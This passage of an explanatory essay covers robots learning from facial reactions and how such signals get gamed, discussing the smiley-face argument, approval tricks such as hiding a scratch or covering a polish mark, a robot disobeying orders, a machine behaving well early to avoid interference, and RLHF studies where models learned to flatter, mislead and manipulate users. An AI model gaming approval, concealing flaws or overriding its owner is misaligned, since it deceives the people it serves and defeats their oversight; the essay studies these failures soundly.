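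For the live test, the taxi kept a probability for each of the six ways to match the three rewards to the three kinds of object. Suppose all six start equally likely. The taxi hits a roadblock, and the network estimates from the person's face a 50% probability that the reward was +6, 30% that it was −1 and 20% that it was −5. The two matches that assign +6 to roadblocks rise from about 17% to 25% each. The two that assign −1 fall to 15% each, and the two that assign −5 fall to 10% each. The taxi then drives as if the most likely match were correct.

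In seven of the ten live sessions, the taxi came to favour rewards that would lead it to drive well, but it became confident that passengers were the best objects to pick up in only three. The observers in these sessions were unpaid friends of the researchers, so they had less reason to care about the taxi's score.

Cui and colleagues also used recorded reactions to test whether the taxi could recover from a bad starting belief. It recovered from four of the six beliefs they tried. The hardest to correct was a 90% belief that roadblocks were worse than parked cars, understandably, since people reacted to both in similar ways. A household robot with this weakness might detect that its owner disliked something, but not whether it was as serious as a broken vase or as minor as a misplaced book.

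The researchers then tried the network on a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants watched the arm make several recorded movements and earned money when it picked the right objects. The network rated how positive their faces looked during each movement. Averaged over the participants, these ratings ranked the eight movements with a τ of 0.70 against the true rewards.

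This is encouraging for the use of anchors, but there were only eight movements, the network had trained on the same people, and the ranking used the average of up to 14 faces, while a robot with one owner would have only one face to watch.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict whether each action was the best one available, how much future reward it would bring and how surprising it was. On new data, these models did no better than always predicting the average. The researchers could therefore use faces to infer something about what had just happened, but not to judge whether an action was wise. On this evidence, a robot that broke a vase while reaching past it might learn from its owner's face only that the breakage was bad, and not that reaching past the vase was a bad idea.

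### Gestures

The taxi study used nods and head shakes as well as faces. The software measured how the head's position changed from frame to frame, then how quickly it moved back and forth. This let the network use head movements without a separate rule for what a nod means.

*React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors* (2024) lists a wider range of gestures that people directed at an interactive character. To praise it or show approval, people gave 42 thumbs-up signs, nodded 18 times and made the "OK" sign 11 times. To show disapproval, they shook their heads 10 times, and frowned, wagged a finger and gave a thumbs down 5 times each. Shrugs were ambiguous, because people used them 11 times to say "I don't know" and 7 times to ask a question. People also punched or boxed at the character 12 times, and a robot should not automatically treat this as criticism.

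These counts show how people communicate with a character, but not whether a machine can learn from them. A thumbs up is easier to interpret than a smile because it has a conventional meaning, at least in many places, so the person in effect provides the label. A robot that knew this convention could observe its owner's expression during a thumbs up, then look for the same expression as a sign of approval when the owner's hands are full. It might learn less about disapproval this way, because thumbs-down signs were much rarer.

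### Recent work on what people do

Research since 2025 has continued to use labels. For example, *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* takes its labels from users' own feedback. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets implicit feedback from people's actions in a shared task instead of their faces.

In their experiment, a robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The method assumes that the same preferences explain what the person does and what they want the robot to do. For example, someone who likes to add the vegetables before the cheese will probably reach for the vegetables first, and will want the robot to pass them first. The robot assumes that the person chooses actions with probability

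P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

where β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and almost always when β is 10.

The robot combines these actions with button presses that signal approval or disapproval of its own behaviour. In simulations, it estimated preferences better with both sources than with only one. Tests with real users showed a similar trend. The method still depends on an assumption about how well people act on their preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

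This work could help robots learn from faces, though it doesn't show that they can. If a robot has learned from someone's actions that they want vegetables first, and then brings the cheese first by mistake, it can observe how they react.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from large numbers of images and texts, and can then answer questions about new images. A robot could give such a model a video of its owner and ask whether the owner looks pleased. Nobody would have to code the owner's expressions or train a network on that owner's face.

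The model would still rely on human labels, because it learned what words such as "pleased" mean from text that people wrote, including descriptions of pictures. Those people could usually see only how someone looked, not how they felt. If they described a frustrated person's smile as happy, the model could learn the same mistake. The labels would come from a huge number of people who had never met the owner, rather than a laboratory expert.

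The model might also ignore the owner's face. If the video showed a vase falling, the model could use what it had learned about people disliking broken vases to answer that the owner was unhappy. This answer would usually be right, and could be very useful to a robot. But it wouldn't help the robot learn about an owner who had always hated the vase.

A good test would separate these two abilities. Researchers could give a model the taxi videos with the objects hidden, as Cui and colleagues did with human observers, and ask it to rank the objects. They could then compare its score with the human average of 0.21 and the best human score of 0.57. High accuracy on posed faces would not be a substitute, because posed frustration looks different from real frustration. None of the experiments with taxis, sketches, games or grips tested a vision-language model.

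### Learning with no labels at all

None of these systems learned what was good for a person from faces or gestures without labels. This section covers only a few studies from a large field, and few of them are recent, so others may have succeeded. The closest successes used speech, brain signals and clicks, and even those relied on assumptions about the task or about people.

The taxi experiment could be turned into a test of learning without labels. Researchers would hide the rewards from the learner and use them only to score it at the end. Suppose that a passenger counts as 1 and anything else as 0. A taxi that heads for objects at random then earns about ⅓ on average, and the best policy earns 1. For the guarantee in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* to apply, the gap between the decoder's average output after good and bad events would have to satisfy

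(1 − ⅓) × gap > ⅓

so the gap would have to be larger than 0.5. Li and colleagues' network had a gap of 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 for visitors who only had to press keys. For those who had a leaderboard and thought their expressions counted, the gap was 0.79 − 0.25 = 0.54. If people watching the taxi reacted like these visitors, the guarantee would apply only if they were unusually expressive.

The learner might still succeed without the guarantee. With a gap of 0.31, the right reading would score about 0.21 and the reversed one about 0.10, so the learner would choose the right one if these were the only two candidates. Finding the decoder would be harder. Li and colleagues' network learned from more than 200,000 labelled key presses, while the taxi study has 51 sessions of video, and a search without labels could easily settle on facial movements unrelated to the taxi.

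## When the learned signal tracks the wrong quantity

A robot can pursue the wrong quantity in two ways. It may misread a reaction from the start, like the robot that took its owner's grimaces at a broken vase for approval. Or it may read a reaction fairly well until it learns how to produce that reaction, after which the reaction no longer indicates what it used to.

The second failure can start with a harmless action. Suppose the robot discovers that its owner, who smiles after 50% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones, smiles more if it plays a favourite song as it finishes a job. With the song on, the owner smiles after 90% of both good and bad outcomes. The likelihood ratio of a smile has fallen from 5/3 to 1, so a smile is no longer evidence of how well the robot did the job. A robot that kept using the old ratio would conclude that its work had improved a great deal.

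A designer can use an anchor such as the misplaced cup to catch a misreading. But that check wouldn't catch the problem with the song, because smiles were a fair guide in every record the robot made before it started playing music.

### Utility and charm

An invented model shows what happens when a robot chooses actions by the reactions they get. Suppose that each possible action has a reaction score, and that

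reaction score = utility + charm

Charm is whatever makes the owner react well without doing them any good, such as a cheerful tune or a comic wobble. Utility and charm are independent of each other, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0. Utility has a variance of 1 and charm has a variance of 4, so actions differ more in how charming they are than in how good they are. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, and utility contributes a fifth of it. The expected utility of an action is therefore a fifth of its score:

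E[utility | score] = score × 1 / (1 + 4)

An action with a score of 5 has an expected utility of only 1, and the other 4 points come, on average, from charm. The action has a 13% chance of having a utility below 0, which would make it worse than the average action.

The robot in this model reads reactions correctly, and better actions get higher scores on average, with a correlation of 0.45. But charm usually accounts for most of the highest score. If the robot picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 actions, that action will have a score of about 7.2 and a utility of about 1.4. The highest utility among the 1,000 would be about 3.2.

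So far the robot still does some good, and it does more good if it has more actions to choose from. This changes if a few actions get high scores in some other way. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is a trick that scores 20 but has a utility of −3:

| Actions considered | Utility of the top scorer if there is no trick | Chance of at least one trick | Expected utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1% | 0.65 |
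| 100 | 1.12 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 63% | −1.36 |

A designer who tested the robot with 10 actions and then with 100 would probably never see the trick. The designer would find the robot slightly more useful with 100 actions, but it would do harm with 1,000.

### A machine that loves smiles

The best-known argument about this danger began with a proposal to use facial expressions as a reward. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to ensure that machines much cleverer than people would be good for them. He thought laws for robots would always be ambiguous and worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes, so he proposed giving the machines an emotion instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more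 complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy.

Hibbard saw some of the risks. A machine that maximised average happiness might get reinforcement for causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested that it value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also wanted machines to predict future happiness and to consider measures such as health and wealth.

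Yudkowsky objected in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The argument needs four premises:

1. The machine's reward comes from a recogniser that learned from examples of happy and unhappy people.
2. Many rules fit those examples equally well but disagree about things that were not among them.
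3. A powerful enough machine could make such things, and this would be an easier way to get reward than making people happy.
4. The machine does what earns the most reward, even if it can tell that its designers wanted something else.

The machine would also pass its early tests. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so a bad rule and a good one would lead to the same behaviour.

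### Many rules for the same examples

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, defends the second premise by counting the possible rules for recognising smiles. A 256 by 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule sorts each image into one of two groups, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Any realistic set of examples is consistent with a vast number of these rules. Which one the machine adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule that its learning method favours.

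The count alone doesn't show that a machine will learn a bad rule, because learning methods don't treat all rules as equally likely. Yudkowsky argues that nothing guarantees that the rule a method favours matches what people want. He illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which he admits may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photos perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

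HappyFaces, a benchmark that the company Aligned AI released in 2022, recreates this problem with facial expressions. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every unhappy face has the word "SAD". A program can label all of these images correctly from either the mouth or the word. The benchmark also supplies unlabelled images that mix the two, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The program has to use these to identify the two features and learn a separate classifier for each.

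A program that has found both features still can't tell which one the designer meant, but it can ask about a smiling face marked "SAD", and a single answer would show which was intended. A household robot could do the same if its owner had always smiled and said "thank you" at the same time. It would have to distinguish the two signals before it could look for occasions when only one of them occurs.

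### Is the machine too clever to be fooled?

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions, namely that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He also argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one type of neural network, and that even this type could learn to tell the two faces apart.

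The machine could have both properties if they belonged to different parts of it. Its planner might correctly distinguish the tiny faces from people, while the part that supplies the reward counts them as smiles. Hibbard's 2001 proposal makes this fairly likely, because designers build the recogniser from relatively simple machines and then hard-wire it.

Hibbard had given a better answer in an earlier message, quoted in *Magical Categories*, where he argued that people able to build a super-intelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Such a recogniser would reject the tiny faces, and a designer who knew of the problem could also include some as negative examples. Hibbard's argument is less reassuring about imitations that nobody has thought of. People can see at once that a molecular smiley face shouldn't count, but Yudkowsky argues that they judge this by drawing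 on their own wishes, and that photographs of smiling people don't contain this information.

Yudkowsky also drops the second premise. Even if the recogniser agreed with Hibbard about every facial expression, a machine that maximised smiles could fix a permanent smile on a real human face and make copies of it. The recogniser would classify every one of those smiles as genuine, but they would no longer show that anyone was happy. In the household robot example, this is the problem with the song, not the vase, so a more accurate camera wouldn't help.

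This version of the argument is harder to answer, but it applies to a machine that maximises smiles, whereas Hibbard wanted the machine to maximise happiness, with smiles as one of several signs of it. He could reply that a good recogniser would distinguish a fixed smile from happiness. The recogniser would then have to detect happiness when faces no longer show it.

One reader of the essay also pointed out that a machine that counted smiles, and expected to manufacture huge numbers of them later, would gain almost nothing from the few it got by pleasing its programmers. Its main reason to behave well would be to stop them from interfering, so good behaviour in early tests would be even weaker evidence about what the machine was pursuing.

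The philosopher Colin Allen, whose comments appear with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), objects to the third premise. He complains that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a time when the machine is superhuman without giving any clue about how this would happen. Allen thinks the risks may depend on the engineering, so machines descended from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from those descended from military robots.

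This is a fair criticism of the galaxy example, but the argument also works on a much smaller scale. The third premise requires only that some way of getting smiles is easier than doing what the owner wants. A household robot could get them by putting on a comedy when its owner comes home, which takes no molecular engineering. The damage would also be much smaller, and the owner could switch the robot off.

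### Hibbard's revisions

In 2004, Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness, and recognised happiness reinforces the machine's actions. If the machine counted a fixed smile as happiness, people could disagree, and their disagreement would change the recogniser.

This is an improvement as long as people can give honest answers. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would have a reason to produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" Agreement is probably harder to fake than a smile, but a robot that chooses how to word its questions can influence the answers.

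Another revision defines utility in terms of the machine's learned model of the world, which it builds from both its observations and its actions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes this to prevent self-delusion, in which a machine interferes with its own observations to make them look good. For example, a robot that scored what its camera saw could tape a photograph of its smiling owner over the lens. With the model-based definition, the photograph wouldn't count as a smile, because the robot's model would include the fact that it had taped it there. But the robot could still alter its owner's actual face to produce a smile, which the model would correctly register.

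Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tries to address this problem. He argues that people can't adequately describe their values in rules, so machines should learn those values statistically. He also wants a machine to evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If a robot considered drugging its owner tomorrow, it would judge the result by the values of today's undrugged owner, so the drugged owner's delight would count only if today's owner wanted it.

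Having a robot use only its owner's current values seems to block the simplest ways of manipulating people, but the robot would then give no weight to how those values might change. An owner who finds jigsaws boring today might come to love them next year. People change their minds through learning as well as through manipulation, and the robot would need some way to tell these apart. Informed preferences raise much the same problem when new knowledge changes what someone cares about.

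### Would it notice its own mistake?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, disputes the fourth premise. The title refers to a machine that tries to make people happy by connecting them to a supply of dopamine. Loosemore argues that any machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong because concepts such as happiness have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut its calculations short. If its programmers protested that its plan resulted from a design error, it would have strong evidence that they were right. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't.

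Loosemore thinks a machine with such a contradiction at its core would never become very intelligent, because if it ignored inconvenient evidence about the dopamine, it would presumably have ignored inconvenient evidence many times before. He expects more capable machines to work by "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can, so that no single goal could override everything else. He says human minds already work this way.

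Loosemore also discusses adding code that checks the machine's plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, he adds that Yudkowsky's scenario makes efficiency the machine's top priority, and that designers could easily rank it lower.

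One reader replied that a machine built to maximise a quantity called B001 would maximise B001. It might realise that its designers had wanted something else, say B002, but nothing in its design would make it care. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, not as the code defines it. He said that his essay was about the gap between the two, and that the reader was repeating the standard view without addressing his argument. Another reader then accused him of switching between the two senses, but Loosemore dismissed the comment as rude and incoherent without answering it.

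The first reader's reply is convincing. The machine might have arrived at the dopamine plan without the error of reasoning that Loosemore attributes to it. It can believe, correctly and without contradiction, that its designers wanted people to flourish, that it gets reward for smiles, and that dopamine produces smiles. Knowing that it is fallible might lead the machine to check whether dopamine really produces smiles, but not whether smiles are worth producing.

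Loosemore is right, though, that designers can build a machine that takes protests into account. If its goal is to do what people want, and it treats its estimate of what they want as uncertain, then a protest is evidence that the estimate is wrong. Intelligence alone wouldn't give the machine this goal. A rule that it must ask before acting would also prevent the scenario of the rewired programmers, as long as the machine treated the rule as a fixed limit and not as another score to raise.

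### A score or a piece of evidence

Cederborg distinguishes between a learner that tries to get good evaluations from ordinary people and one that tries to do what those people want, using evaluations to find out what that is. He suggests that designers work out which one they are building by imagining that the learner has found a trick for getting more approval, such as learning slowly so that the lessons last longer. A designer who sees this as a success wants a learner that collects approval, while one who sees it as a failure wants something else and has probably made a wrong assumption about what approval means.

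The two learners would treat the same tricks very differently. Looking sad belongs on the list because people often console a robot that seems upset:

| Trick | Why it raises approval | What the approval is worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a scratch under a tablecloth | The owner sees a tidy table | It shows nothing about whether the scratch matters |
| Spilling crumbs in secret and sweeping them up | The owner praises the sweeping | It shows that the owner likes a clean floor, which was clean before the spill |
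| Learning slowly | The owner stops giving praise when the lessons end | It adds little to what the robot could have learned already |
| Looking sad after a failure | The owner consoles the robot instead of blaming it | It shows how the owner responds to sad looks |

Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that revealing a possible mistake can lower the score a learner expects while making the person's evaluation more accurate. Suppose a robot has cleaned a table with a strong polish and left a faint mark. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner doesn't mind such marks, in which case each use of the polish is worth 1, and a 40% chance that the owner does mind, in which case each use is worth −2. Not using the polish is worth 0.

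The robot is sure to get a smile if it covers the mark, but has a 40% chance of getting a frown if it points to it. A robot that maximised smiles would therefore cover the mark and keep using the polish.

A robot that treats smiles as evidence learns nothing from a guaranteed smile. Without further information, the expected utility of using the polish is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so the robot would stop using it and get 0. If the robot shows the owner the mark and gets a clear reaction, whether a smile or a frown, it can keep using the polish if the owner doesn't mind and stop otherwise. This is worth an average of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per cleaning, or 30 over the next 50, so the robot accepts the risk of a frown.

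### When the robot is wrong about reactions

Treating reactions as evidence helps only to the extent that the robot's model of reactions is accurate. In the charm example, a robot that knew the variances would estimate that an action with a score of 5 had a utility of 1. A robot that believed charm had a variance of only 0.25 would estimate the utility as 5 × 1 / 1.25 = 4. It would then accept noise or broken crockery that lowered utility by almost 4 in exchange for something worth 1.

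Even the right variances don't change which action looks best. If the robot divides every score by 5, the highest-scoring action still comes first, so the robot picks the same action as a score maximiser. Its estimate of the action's worth is more realistic, which helps it decide whether to act at all, but a trick that scores 20 still ranks above every action that scores less.

To choose differently, the robot has to know that some scores are more trustworthy than others. Suppose that tidying to music scores 5 and tidying in silence scores 3, and that the robot knows charm has a variance of 4 with music but only 0.25 in silence. The expected utilities are then 5 / 5 = 1 with music and 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 in silence, so it should tidy in silence. A robot that had never considered how music affects its owner's mood would choose the music, however carefully it reasoned about evidence.

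Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a similar problem with orders in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). They considered a person who sometimes gives a robot the wrong order. One robot always follows the latest order. Another uses the orders to infer what the person wants, and disobeys if it estimates that a different action would serve the person better. The second robot can do better than the first if it has a good model of the person.

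This advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues examined robots that were mistaken about how rational the person was, or about which features of the world the person cared about. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. It cannot represent the real reason for an order, so it may attribute the order to human error. They suggest that robots decide when to obey but lean towards obedience, and they also look at how a robot might start to detect that its model is wrong.

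Steve's security robot stays hidden against his orders. This saves him the price of a robot if the robot has correctly learned what he cares about. If it has left something out, it is simply disobeying him, and its explanation makes the disobedience look justified when it isn't.

The lesson is harder to apply to faces because a facial expression is usually much less clear than an order. A robot can obey "leave the jigsaw alone" even if its model rates another action higher, but it can't obey a frown without first interpreting it. The nearest equivalent would be to stop whenever the owner looks displeased, but this would sometimes interrupt useful work, because people also frown at things unrelated to the robot.

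### Language models trained on approval

Companies have already trained machines on approval from large numbers of people, though using buttons and ratings instead of faces. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started flattering users. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

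The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback, then asked people to judge the models' answers in a limited time. Training made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by about 18 on programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but training had favoured answers that looked right to a hurried judge.

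In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly reveal the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but not how often it does so with real people.

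Later work suggests that people's own ratings would not correct the problem. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, flattering answers made participants more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict with someone. Yet participants rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

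It is unclear whether facial reactions would be a better signal than ratings. They could help because people's faces may show doubts they are too polite to express in a rating. But a compliment can make someone smile before they consider whether it is true, so a model rewarded for smiles might learn to flatter even faster than one trained on ratings.

### Showing the owner everything

The simplest protection is to let the owner see the whole result before the robot reads the reaction. Suppose an owner who sees only a bare floor smiles 80% of the time, whether or not there is dust under the rug. The smile has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the robot no information about the dust. If the robot lifts the rug first, the owner might smile after 80% of clean results and 20% of dusty ones. The ratio is then 4, and hiding dust makes a smile less likely.

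The robot shouldn't decide what counts as the whole result. If it can choose what to show, it may learn to lift the corner of the rug with no dust under it. A designer could require it to show a random sample of the places it has cleaned, or to play back a recording of its work. Owners would soon tire of inspecting everything, so the sample would have to be small. Some results, such as a polish that ruins the table over several years, also can't be shown in time.

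Showing the owner the result also doesn't stop charm from influencing their reaction. An owner who has seen the whole room may still smile because of the music.

### Comparing several signals

A robot could compare its owner's face with other signals, such as their voice. Suppose that face and voice each give a score made up of utility plus charm, that charm has a variance of 4 in both, and that both scores are 5. If the charm in the voice is independent of the charm in the face, the expected utility rises from 1 to

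(5/4 + 5/4) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 1.7

With 16 independent signals that all had a score of 5, the expected utility would be 4. But if the same song makes a person's face and voice equally cheerful, the second signal only repeats the first, and the expected utility is still 1. A robot that wrongly assumed the signals were independent would become more confident without having learned anything new.

The most useful second signal is therefore one that goes wrong for different reasons from the first. The owner's later actions may be a good choice. If an owner smiles at the bookshelf but rearranges the books the next morning, the rearranging provides information that the smile didn't. Hibbard's idea of measuring health as well as happiness has the same advantage, since a comedy can make someone smile but won't lower their blood pressure for a year.

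Disagreement between signals can also indicate that one of them is misleading. The students in Hoque and Picard's study smiled at a web form that frustrated them. If a robot had detected groans at the same time, it would have had reason to give the smiles less weight as a sign of pleasure.

Using several signals doesn't fully protect against a learner that is trained to maximise their total. The learner would look for actions that raise all of them at once, and some of these might help the owner while others only raise the readings. Designers could leave one signal out of the robot's training and use it only to test the result. For example, they could train the robot on smiles and hold out the number of books the owner rearranges. If both went up after a month of learning, the designers would know that something was wrong.

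### Staying unsure

A robot that remains uncertain what reactions mean has a reason to be careful. In the charm example, an action with a score of 5 has a 13% chance of being worse than average. That risk is acceptable when choosing where to put a cup. Before doing something it can't undo, such as throwing away a box of old letters, the robot should ask or wait for better evidence.

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the right possibilities. A robot that is unsure how much its owner likes shelved books, but certain that smiles are about books, will still misinterpret the smiles that the song causes. Designers can partly compensate by making the robot distrust scores far above any in its earlier records. If ordinary actions rarely score above 7, an action that scores 20 is more likely to have raised the score without helping the owner than to be unusually helpful.

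The robot can also pick at random from the highest-scoring actions instead of always picking the top scorer. Suppose it picks from the top 100 of the 1,000 actions in the earlier table. On average there is one trick among the 1,000, and it will be among those 100, so the chance of choosing it is about 1% instead of 63%. The expected utility is about 0.75, compared with −1.36 for a robot that picks the top scorer. If there were no tricks, however, the robot would get only about 0.78 instead of 1.45. Jessica Taylor, who studied this approach, called such a learner a quantilizer.

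The method works only if tricks are rare on the list of actions. If the robot compiled the list itself by searching for whatever made its owner smile, half of the entries might be tricks, and choosing at random among the highest-ranked entries would be no safer than choosing the top one. The list would have to come from somewhere else, such as recordings of how people tidy their own living rooms.
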